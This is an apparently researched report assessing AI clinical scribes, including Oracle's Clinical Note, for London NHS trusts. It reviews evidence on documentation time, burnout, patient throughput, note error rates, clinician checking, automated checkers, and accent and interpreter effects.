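The doctors who have spoken publicly about the tool value more than the time it saves. Lyons, a clinician for more than 30 years, said on Perspectives on Health Tech that she could look at her patients and talk to them directly for the first time in a long while. She no longer has to switch between talking and typing or worry about her spelling, and she thinks she listens better. Some patients have told her they like the eye contact and feel heard. Cavlan says much the same, and that appointments are no longer a memory test.

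Finishing on time also matters to them. Cavlan's Monday afternoon clinic now regularly finishes on time for the first time in a decade. One of Lyons's colleagues stopped writing up notes after clinic within about a day of starting with the tool, and no longer has scraps of paper to dispose of. Another colleague, who is dyslexic, took to it from the first day. An average saving in minutes could easily hide a benefit like that, because constant typing strains some people much more than others.

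Lyons also likes that the tool records all the surgical risks she discusses with a patient. Robin Kearney of Milton Keynes told Oracle that colleagues who see the same patient can now read the plan within a few minutes, which used to be very difficult. Cavlan credits Oracle with quickly making changes that clinicians suggested. He says the tool has raised morale, including among the technical staff who support it.

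Most of this testimony comes from Oracle's podcast, where an Oracle director interviewed the doctors and neither described a case where the tool failed. Still, a consultant is a good judge of whether her own clinic finishes on time.

She is a less reliable judge of whether the notes are right. Kearney says the tool has made his more accurate, but none of the four trusts has published an audit comparing a sample of notes with the recordings. AI scribes make mistakes, and without such an audit nobody outside the trusts can tell whether clinicians saved time by checking the drafts too quickly.

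Data from patients is missing as well. Cavlan mentions positive feedback from them but gives no numbers, and the two-thirds who thought consultations had improved were all clinicians. Oracle's *AtlantiCare gives providers more time to listen to patients* reports that patient satisfaction scores rose after the tool arrived, but not by how much. No pilot trust has published data on whether patients recovered better, understood their treatment better or needed fewer return visits. Detecting changes in health would take a large study, but faster letters should be much easier to demonstrate. Milton Keynes, for example, could compare appointment dates with letter dates before and after the pilot.

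## What trials of other AI scribes found

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of Clinical Note. Researchers have tested several of its competitors more rigorously, and those results are the best available guide to what Barts might find if it ran a controlled study of its own. But most of the studies took place in the United States, and the products differ in how closely they connect to the EPR.

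### The nine-site London study

The largest British study tested TORTUS, an AI scribe from a British start-up. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, led the study from May 2024 to April 2025, and NHS England sponsored it. According to the hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), clinicians used the tool in 17,452 consultations at hospitals, a GP surgery, a mental health service and the London Ambulance Service. The study's count of nine sites includes the surgery twice because it took part twice.

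TORTUS ran alongside the EPR and didn't connect to it at every site. Clinical Note puts its drafts straight into Millennium, so a similar study of Oracle's tool might find a somewhat larger saving.

The two most quoted results are a 23.5% increase in direct interaction with patients and an 8.2% fall in appointment length. They come from a small part of the study that covered 104 clinicians at five sites and 2,095 consultations, about half of them with the scribe. An observer sat in the room and pressed a button in a timing app whenever the clinician changed task. Direct care meant talking to or examining the patient without doing anything else at the same time, so it excluded typing and reading the screen.

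The observers watched each clinician for at least nine consultations without the tool, then at least nine with it. Comparing clinicians with themselves accounts for some being faster than others, but not for other changes between the two periods, such as clinicians getting used to being watched. The clinicians had also volunteered, and the analysis left out those who dropped out or didn't follow the protocol.

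Direct care rose from a median of 70.0% of the appointment to 86.5%, and the median appointment shortened from 18.4 minutes to 16.9. The 23.5% is therefore the relative increase in the share of the appointment spent on direct care. Because appointments were also shorter, the time with patients grew by only about 13%, from roughly 12.9 minutes to 14.6. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), which announced its supplier registry, cited the same result as evidence that clinicians could "spend nearly a quarter more time with patients". NHS England also said that AI scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation, which is more than the 1.5-minute reduction in the London study.

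By the same rough calculation, clinicians spent about 3.2 fewer minutes per appointment on the computer and other indirect work. They used a little over half of that time to talk to and examine the patient, and the rest shortened the appointment. The extra time with the patient seems worthwhile, but it leaves less than half of the saving for seeing other patients.

The observers' figures also exclude work done after the patient had left. If a doctor used to type during the appointment and now checks the draft afterwards, the figures include the typing saved but not the checking added. They also miss most of the benefit for a doctor who used to write everything up in the evening. Clinicians in the study were more satisfied with the time it took to review and edit their notes, so the uncounted checking was probably not burdensome for most of them, though one said combining the AI's summary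 with their usual template took longer than before.

Great Ormond Street's earlier tests of TORTUS suggest that the saving may not be the same everywhere. Consultations were 26.3% shorter when actors played the patients, but stayed at about 20 minutes in a pilot with 11 clinicians and real families at the hospital. The share of consultation time spent on direct care in the pilot rose from 71% to 80%. Patient satisfaction in the main study didn't change significantly, perhaps because it was already very high.

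### The £834 million estimate

The best-known financial claim for AI scribes in the NHS comes from the emergency department at St George's Hospital in south London. When 24 clinicians there used TORTUS, the average number of patients each saw per shift rose from 9.10 to 10.36, and time spent on documentation roughly halved. Great Ormond Street puts the increase in patients seen at 13.4%. St George's compared the department before and after, without a control group, so changes in staffing or patient arrivals could account for some of the rise.

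York Health Economics Consortium, which Great Ormond Street commissioned, turned these results into a national figure:

- It took eight patients per shift and 12 minutes of documentation for each. Halving the documentation saves about 47 minutes per shift.
- It assumed that doctors could use 80% of the saved time to see more patients, and arrived at about 0.84 of an extra patient per shift.
- It valued each extra patient at £323.47, the average cost of an emergency attendance.
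- It multiplied the result by 220 shifts a year and by England's 11,055 full-time-equivalent emergency doctors, which gives £658 million.
- It valued the 47 minutes separately at £93 an hour, a doctor's wage, which gives another £176 million.

Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* gives the total as £834 million a year, but this counts some of the time twice. The total includes £176 million in wages saved over all 47 minutes, plus £658 million for the patients doctors see in 80% of those same minutes. Counting each minute once would reduce the total to about £694 million.

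That still wouldn't be money a trust could spend, because the doctors earn the same as before and each extra patient needs nurses, tests and sometimes a bed. The consortium's list of inputs also leaves out the price of the software. The claim of 9,259 extra attendances a day, from the same calculation, assumes that every emergency doctor in England is at work that day. If each doctor worked 220 shifts a year, the average would be nearer 5,600.

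The consortium warned that its data came from one hospital and a small number of clinicians, and that staffing and local pressures would affect how much of the time saved went into seeing patients. The estimate is best read as what the extra capacity might be worth if every emergency doctor in the country got the same results as about two dozen volunteers.

### What happened when researchers chose at random who got a scribe

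In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to three groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one got its rival Nabla, and the control group wrote notes as usual. The trial covered 14 specialties and ran for two months from November 2024. The main outcome was the time doctors spent in each note, measured from the record system's logs.

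Nabla cut that time by 9.5% compared with the control group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.8% to 17.2%. The time fell by 1.7% with DAX Copilot, with an interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise. The trial found no clear saving from DAX, but it didn't rule out one about as large as Nabla's, so it is only weak evidence that Nabla is the better product.

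The savings look small when measured in seconds. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a fall of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no AI scribe, got 18 seconds faster over the same period, so only 23 seconds per note can be attributed to the tool. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in a day, that adds up to less than eight minutes.

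Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, but the researchers averaged the time saved over all visits. If the whole saving came from the visits where doctors used Nabla, it would be about 80 seconds in each of those visits. The 23-second average is more useful for a trust paying for every clinician.

The results for wellbeing were more encouraging. Doctors with either tool scored about 7% better than the control group on a burnout questionnaire. DAX users felt better despite saving hardly any time, so time may not be the main reason clinicians like these tools. Typing while somebody describes their symptoms is tiring, even if it doesn't take long. But the doctors knew which group they were in, and being given or denied a new tool may have affected their answers. Lukac and colleagues treat these results as provisional.

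In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) mainly studied wellbeing. Their stepped-wedge trial included 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the outpatient clinics of UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. All of them eventually got Abridge, an American AI scribe, in three randomly assigned waves. Those still waiting served as the control group.

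Scores fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale that combines exhaustion with feeling detached from other people at work. The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, narrowly missing the trial's threshold for statistical significance, which was stricter than usual because there were two main outcomes.

The trial also found a larger time saving than the one at UCLA. Wolfe and Welsh (2026) report in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann removed some extreme values that their own data processing had created, the saving was still about 20 minutes, but the apparent fall in work outside normal hours was no longer significant.

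Of the tools in these studies, Abridge as used at UW Health may be the closest to Clinical Note. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, it was integrated into the clinics' Epic record system. Participants used it for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA. They had to be willing to use it, complete the training and see at least 20 patients a week. Like Imperial's first users, they were keen, which probably explains part of the difference between the two trials.

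UW Health chose the stepped design partly because it couldn't give the tool to everyone at once. Barts is in much the same position with Clinical Note. If Barts chose the next clinics at random, it would get a control group without delaying the rollout or buying extra licences.

### What a missing control group leaves open

In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) report that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with the AI scribe Abridge. The study covered six American health systems and had no control group. Its burnout figures came from 186 people.

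Some of those clinicians might have felt better a month later anyway, since people tend to volunteer for help when things are going badly, and a bad month is often followed by a more ordinary one. Of the 451 people who took part, only 272 completed both surveys, and anyone who gave up on the tool had less reason to fill in the second. The second survey put the words "With Abridge" before the questions, which reminded people what they were judging. Answers weren't anonymous, and Abridge sent out the surveys at five of the six organisations. Barts's survey has a similar weakness, since Oracle staff helped to run it.

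The improvement may still have been real. The Wisconsin trial, which used the same product and had a control group, also found less exhaustion. But nobody can say how many of the 13 percentage points were due to Abridge. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at a single American medical group, found no significant change in burnout.

Measurements of time need a control group too, even when they come from software logs. In a simple before-and-after study, the 18 seconds that UCLA's control group saved would have counted as a benefit of the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of early research, includes a study of 3,442 doctors in which non-users also got faster. Time per note fell by half a minute among users of an AI scribe, from 5.3 minutes to 4.8, but it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users in the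 same organisation. The difference between the groups was about 12 seconds.

If clinicians at Barts without the tool also got a few per cent faster, Clinical Note would account for only part of the 10–15% fall recorded in the trust's logs.

In the single-group pilot, as at Barts, what clinicians reported differed from what the software recorded. Most participants reported saving hours of work outside clinic each week. The logs showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The log analysis excluded less frequent users, which should have made the saving look larger.

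### Pooling the results

Gong, Bang and Lee published a meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, in August 2026. They found 21 studies of medical AI that had measured workload or burnout with an established questionnaire. Only some of these were about AI scribes, mostly Abridge and DAX Copilot, and each pooled result combines results from two or three studies.

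The pooled estimate for documentation time was a small reduction, but its confidence interval ran from a large reduction to a moderate increase. This is weak evidence against time savings, because Gong and colleagues had only two studies to combine after excluding research that measured time without also measuring workload. A study as large as the one of 3,442 doctors could provide better evidence about time than their pooled estimate.

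Across three studies, the odds of burnout roughly halved on average, with an odds ratio of 0.47 (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86), where 1 would mean no effect. Gong and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new place. It ran from 0.06 to 3.82, so based on these studies, burnout at a hospital that adopts an AI scribe could almost vanish, stay the same or get considerably worse. An interval this wide is almost inevitable with so few studies.

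A more basic problem with the burnout figure is that all three studies compared the same clinicians before and after they got the tool, without control groups, and pooling the results doesn't fix that. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low. They rated the evidence that AI scribes reduce mental workload as moderate certainty, although again the participants were mostly early adopters who had volunteered.

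The review also found no study that had properly measured the effort of checking what the AI wrote. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, argues that AI often moves work from writing to checking and may pass some of it to nurses and assistants. The randomised trials are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because clinicians reported less exhaustion even though their work included checking. The argument could still hold for staff who weren't surveyed, such as a secretary who now has to correct letters.

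Some logs may also leave out the time clinicians spend checking drafts. In Olson and colleagues' study, clinicians edited their drafts on Abridge's website before the text went into the record, so the record system wouldn't have timed that work. Because Barts clinicians edit theirs in Millennium, the trust's logs should give a fairer picture of editing time than those of a hospital with a separate app.

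### Time saved and patients seen

Several of these studies measured both how much time clinicians saved and how many patients they saw. The two were not closely related.

| Setting | AI scribe | Time saved | Patients seen | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department, St George's | TORTUS | About 6 minutes of documentation per patient | Up from 9.10 to 10.36 per shift | Great Ormond Street Hospital |
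| London ambulance crews | TORTUS | 2.8 minutes per patient taken to hospital | Down 0.7% per shift | Great Ormond Street Hospital |
| London ambulance telephone staff | TORTUS | 2 minutes per call | 2.3 per hour, against 2.0 for colleagues | Great Ormond Street Hospital |
| Outpatient clinics, one US pilot | Abridge | 1.8 minutes per appointment | No significant change | Wolfe and Welsh |

The ambulance service shows why the type of work matters. Someone who assesses patients by telephone can usually take the next call as soon as the last one ends, so saving two minutes on each call leaves time for more calls. An ambulance crew has to drive to the patient and then to the hospital, and may have to wait there to hand the patient over. Saving a few minutes of writing does little to shorten the driving or waiting. The telephone result is less certain than it looks, because it compares 11 pilot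 users with their colleagues, and the pilot users may have been quicker to begin with.

The best evidence on outpatients comes from a study of five American health systems. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, researchers compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who didn't have them. Users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation. Over five days that is 80 minutes, enough for four 20-minute appointments, but they saw only about half an extra patient a week.

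Clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, so their total time in it fell by only 13 minutes a day. The researchers don't know how clinicians used the rest, but time in the record outside working hours was much the same in both groups. Clinicians may have spent part of it on longer conversations with patients, as in London.

American clinics usually earn more when they see more patients, so they have a strong reason to fill any gaps in their schedules. Even so, the extra visits brought in only $167 a month for each clinician with a scribe. Wolfe and Welsh describe another large American study, of 1,565 doctors, in which those who used a scribe saw 0.8 more patients a week than those who didn't.

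Clinicians' estimates of their spare capacity don't seem to have risen much either. In Olson and colleagues' study, they agreed slightly more often that they could fit in an urgent patient, but their estimate of how many they could add stayed at about two per session. Some people in the London study worried about being expected to see "patient after patient". One said that typing up a session was part of how they processed it. In that sort of work, a clinician who no longer has to type may still not be ready for the next patient.

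Using a scribe more often would probably save more time. At the five American health systems, clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits had three times the average reduction in documentation time, but only 32% of users used it that often. These clinicians may also have been the ones it suited best, so a trust that persuaded others to use it more might not see the same savings.

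The effect of AI scribes is harder to judge in emergency departments, which matter here because Barts plans to use Clinical Note in its own. The rise at St George's is plausible, because Wolfe and Welsh cite a review that found, with low certainty, that doctors saw roughly one extra patient per ten-hour shift when a person was employed to write their notes. AI scribes may save less time than human ones. In an American emergency department that tried both, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's notes with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

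Doctors in Stanford's emergency department spent 28% less time on documentation during their shifts when they used DAX Copilot. However, they chose which patients to use it with, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. They used it in about 11% of cases, and Wolfe and Welsh report that these tended to involve less urgent patients who didn't need an interpreter. Notes for those patients might well have been quicker to write anyway. East London's emergency departments see many people who are very ill or speak little English, and it is hard to tell from the Stanford result how much time a scribe would save with them.

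## How often AI scribes make errors and whether clinicians catch them

Neither Oracle nor any of the pilot trusts appears to have published an error rate for Clinical Note, so the evidence on mistakes comes from other AI scribes. The most detailed study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), audited three commercial products in August 2026. Every example in this table comes from that audit.

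| Type of error | In the consultation | In the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | The doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no diagnosis |
| Fabrication | The patient's name was inaudible | The name "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Wrong attribution | The patient's maternal grandmother had had cancer | Cancer in the patient's mother |
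| Wrong drug | The patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose |
| History written up as an examination | The doctor said, on the telephone, that an examination wasn't possible | An examination section describing the patient's rash |
| Plan recorded as done | The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) | An ECG performed in clinic that day |
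| Retracted treatment recorded as given | The doctor suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead | Thumb splint applied |

One of the most dangerous errors was a false allergy. A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies. The answer was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so the next doctor to read the note might have withheld it.

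The software can record a doctor's question as the patient's statement when it confuses the two speakers, according to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described worse cases. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy orders, which took place when a nurse came into the room.

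Recording a splint that the doctor had mentioned and then retracted didn't fit any published category of error, because the doctor had said the words. All the findings of this kind came from one consultation, which two products wrote up, so they show that the mistake can happen but not how often. A scribe could make a similar mistake with the man with the bad knee, who said he took ibuprofen and then corrected himself.

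### The August 2026 audit

Fox and colleagues tested the three products on 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were mock GP appointments that British clinicians had recorded with actors, and 45 were simulated American appointments. The team wrote the other 40 and planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Two of the products received the audio, while the third received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats. Together, the products wrote 565 notes.

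An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. They found 13,678 possible errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Opus 5 and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. When they disagreed, another OpenAI model decided. After this check, 618 findings remained. Several searches could report the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

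At least one finding remained in 177 notes (31.3%). Under the team's written criteria, 476 of the 617 findings it graded were serious, meaning they could plausibly have changed the patient's treatment or affected their safety.

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, so they often made up the patient's name or sex when the conversation didn't include it. They also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of affected notes fell to 24.8% (95% confidence interval 20.8% to 29.0%). Clinical Note should make fewer of these identity and date errors, since the clinician starts by choosing a patient and appointment in Millennium.

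That figure is fairer for a scribe built into an EPR, but it isn't an estimate for Clinical Note. An out-of-date record can also introduce errors. Fox and colleagues also don't name the products they tested, and nothing suggests that Oracle's is among them. Clinical Note would have been awkward to test this way because it works inside Millennium.

The products had different weaknesses. For example, the largest group of missing diagnoses came entirely from one scribe, which left them out in both of its formats. The share of notes with an error ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across products, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because they didn't all receive the consultations in the same form. The share was 43.4% for the British mock consultations and 28.3% for the American ones. All these figures count invented identities and dates as errors.

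AI models did nearly all the counting, and two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. However, the two also accepted all 13 findings that the AI reviewers had rejected and the team had mixed in as a test. The samples are too small to show whether the AI reviewers were too strict or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

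The team works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and could gain if hospitals worry more about scribes' mistakes. The team published its instructions to the models and the transcript evidence for every finding, but withheld the notes because of the products' terms of use. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method on other notes but can't fully check the original results.

### Why published error rates differ so much

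The most reassuring figures come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, who work for TORTUS, the company whose scribe Great Ormond Street tested. Fifty doctors checked 450 AI-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of the notes' 12,999 sentences. They also judged that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

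These percentages are far lower than 24.8%, even though the transcripts came from the same set of British mock consultations that Fox and colleagues used. Much of the difference arises because these are percentages of sentences, not notes. The average note had about 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% means 0.42 fabricated sentences per note. If no note had more than one, 42% of the notes would have contained a fabrication.

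The two percentages also have different denominators. Fabrications are given as a share of the sentences in the notes, and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which are far more numerous and include small talk. The doctors found 191 fabricated sentences and 1,712 omitted ones, about nine times as many.

Most of the omissions were minor. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment, and found 84 major fabrications and 286 major omissions. That is an average of 0.82 major errors per note, but it covers 18 versions of the software, including some too poor to sell. One version produced 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions in 25 notes. Another version, which gave the model better instructions, produced one major fabrication and ten major omissions.

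The threshold for counting something as an error can matter even more than the unit. Fox and colleagues had Opus 5 review the possible errors in 115 of their notes again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Under the original strict instructions, GPT-5.5 alone would have flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Opus 5 alone. A supplier's low advertised error rate may therefore reflect either a good product or a lenient review.

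Reviewers disagree most about omissions, because they have to decide what a note should have contained. In three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, compared with 23% in their own audit. Their AI reviewers often dismissed an omission because they judged it unimportant or because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

Studies can produce closer results when they count the same thing. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues report that 31 American doctors used a scribe for 7,545 real notes and rated 356 of them. The doctors reported an accidental omission in 18% of the notes they rated, compared with 15.4% in the audit.

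### What a quarter would mean for a clinic

If a quarter of drafts contain an important error, roughly the adjusted rate in the audit, a clinic of ten patients would produce an average of 2.5 drafts with important errors. The chance that all ten drafts have none would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. A consultant who held one such clinic a week would get a full set of drafts without important errors about once every 18 weeks.

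The 5.6% figure assumes that a mistake in one draft doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. In practice, mistakes probably cluster, since a noisy room or a doctor who mumbles would affect the whole clinic. The average would still be 2.5 faulty drafts per clinic, but clinics with none would be more common, and so would clinics with five or six.

Nobody has tested whether the 25% rate applies to Oracle's Clinical Note. If it made an important error in only 5% of drafts, about 60% of ten-patient clinics would have no important errors.

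These are also errors in drafts that the clinician has not yet read. At the 25% rate, a consultant who corrected four out of every five faulty drafts would still sign an average of one faulty note every two clinics.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

It isn't known whether clinicians really correct four out of five. NHS England and the pilot trusts rely on clinicians to check the notes, and the clinician who signs a note is answerable for it. But *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) points out that the published evidence doesn't establish whether doctors are good at this kind of checking, or even whether they do it.

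Clinicians may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In the clearest experiment covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

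Unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram, a doctor checking a note was in the room and has her own memory of the conversation, which should make her harder to mislead. But if she has forgotten what the patient said, she would have to play back the recording or ask, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram again. She may also become less careful about checking if the scribe is usually right. Fox and colleagues cite a workshop held by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medical devices, where participants raised this concern.

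Clinicians seem especially likely to miss omissions, because nothing on the page shows that something was left out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument and adds that later clinicians can't use information that never entered the record.

However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the audit, cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The American doctors also reported noticing omissions in 18% of their own notes, though a survey had asked them to look. Plausible additions can also be hard to spot. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) advises clinicians to check for missing medicines and missing details of the patient's psychological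 and social circumstances, and to look closely at insertions that merely sound right.

Fox and colleagues also cite a more worrying result, from a scribe company that compared two ways of reviewing the same AI notes. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. Either the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes or the automated reviewer raised a lot of false alarms. In a related study, ten clinicians often disagreed about whether a flagged error was genuine, so asking more doctors wouldn't easily settle which explanation is right.

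Trusts can't learn much from the number of complaints either, because most doctors who find a mistake probably just correct it. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that doctors at a large American hospital system sent through the Abridge app. The doctors used it for 50,123 appointments and commented on 467, less than 1%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never left a comment, and one wrote 151. The comments are still useful for deciding what to check. Among those related to safety, 18.5% concerned the names, doses or instructions for medicines, and 9.5% concerned mistakes about who had said what or who was present.

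Careful checking also takes time, which reduces the saving the trust bought the scribe for. If Clinical Note saves 1.2 to 1.8 minutes per patient, as in the earlier example based on Barts's logs, one more minute of checking would use up more than half of that. Published savings depend on how carefully the clinicians in each study checked their notes, so a trust that tells its staff to check more thoroughly should expect to save less time.

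### Using another AI model to check the note

A cheaper option is for a second AI model to check the note against the transcript before the clinician sees it. Fox and colleagues tested this in the companion paper, using 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. They measured the proportion of pairs in which the checker rated the flawed note below the correct one; guessing would give 0.5. Across eight checker designs, the proportion was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, little better than guessing.

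This is probably because asking "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for. Rewording the question didn't help much, but the checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the notes without one.

If 15 notes in every 100 had an omission, that method would find five or six of them and raise about five false alarms. The clinician would have to check each alarm and still read the other notes to find the nine or ten omissions the method had missed. Those rates come from specially prepared notes, and the method needed recalibrating before it worked on notes from the commercial scribes. It also failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, such as when the examination section left out a finding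 mentioned in the conclusion.

Hossain and colleagues also had a model add the missing facts to the draft, which increased the share of relevant content in the notes by up to about seven percentage points. This is a useful gain, but it gives the clinician more AI-written text to check. Oracle hasn't said whether Clinical Note runs a check of either kind.

### The errors in hand-typed notes

Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a human-written note contains at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI notes in their study averaged 0.42 fabrications and 3.8 omissions, which looks slightly better, but different reviewers using different thresholds produced the two sets of figures.

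Fox and colleagues also checked 98 notes written by clinicians, from the same two public collections of simulated consultations as their audit, and found that every one differed materially from its transcript. The British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies and the American ones 7.1. These figures don't show that doctors are worse than the scribes, because more than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts, and a doctor writing a short note leaves some facts out on purpose. The count also used a different method from the audit, so it can't be compared with the audit's 24.8%.

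A fair comparison needs the same reviewers to judge AI and human notes on the same consultations. In one such study, thirty raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen people without knowing which were which. The AI notes scored lower in all five test cases, HealthDay reports. The largest gap was for acute low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points and AI notes 20.3. However, the raters scored qualities like thoroughness and organisation, and people who know someone will grade their notes probably take more care than a doctor finishing notes late in the evening.

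Fox and colleagues cite another comparison, in which a scribe company reported fabrications in 31% of its own AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same appointments. The doctors' rate suggests that the test was very sensitive, but the company had good reason to want a better result for its product.

The reply is right that typed notes contain plenty of errors, but these two comparisons don't support the stronger claim that AI scribes make fewer. Barts could test that claim for Clinical Note by recording some consultations in which the clinician types as usual. Reviewers could then compare the typed notes, the AI drafts and the signed versions of those drafts with the recordings, which would also show how many errors clinicians catch.

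### Accents, interpreters and speech disorders

Barts and Imperial would need to include a wide range of patients in a test like that, because many people in east and north-west London speak English as a second language or use an interpreter to speak to their doctor in Bengali, Gujarati or another language.

Speech recognition gets worse with unfamiliar accents. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) tested leading systems on 50 simulated conversations, some of them medical, between speakers with African accents, and found that the systems performed more than 10% worse than with native accents. Fatapour and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper made significantly more errors when transcribing clinical speech by non-native speakers of English.

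Accents may affect the finished notes less than the transcripts. For *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, British researchers ran mock GP consultations through an AI scribe in every combination of seven accents for doctor and patient. The number of errors in the notes didn't differ significantly by accent, although omissions were slightly more common when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent. The language model may have corrected many of the mistakes in the transcripts. Fatapour and colleagues restored the lost accuracy by having GPT-4o correct Whisper's transcripts.

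A model can correct a misheard word only if the rest of the sentence shows what the word should be. In "my knee hurts when I climb the stars", the last word should obviously be "stairs". In "I take 15 milligrams", nothing shows that the patient said 50. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on clinical speech recognition, lists drug names, measurements, negation, and left versus right among the persistent problems. These details would be the hardest for a language model to guess from context, and getting them wrong can harm patients.

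The accent study also took place in a laboratory. BMJ Future Health's *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (2025) reports that background noise notably increased a scribe's errors, especially omissions. Barts plans to use Clinical Note in emergency departments, where a patient with a strong accent in a crowded room would be a much harder test.

In the same laboratory study, the scribe recognised speech almost perfectly in recordings of people with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder. It did much worse with phonological impairment, a speech disorder in which the speaker regularly leaves out sounds or replaces one with another. An average across all patients would hide these errors, because few patients have such a disorder.

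An interpreter's mistakes can end up in an AI scribe's notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two scribes on five appointments acted out by Spanish-speaking medical students, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. In one appointment, the patient said in Spanish that she didn't hear well and had a ringing in her ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one scribe recorded that she had no other hearing problems.

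A doctor who spoke no Spanish would have made many of the same mistakes as the scribes. Scribes sometimes did better because they could also pick up the patient's speech. The scribe with Spanish support recorded a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. The test was small, and no equivalent has been found for Bengali or Gujarati.

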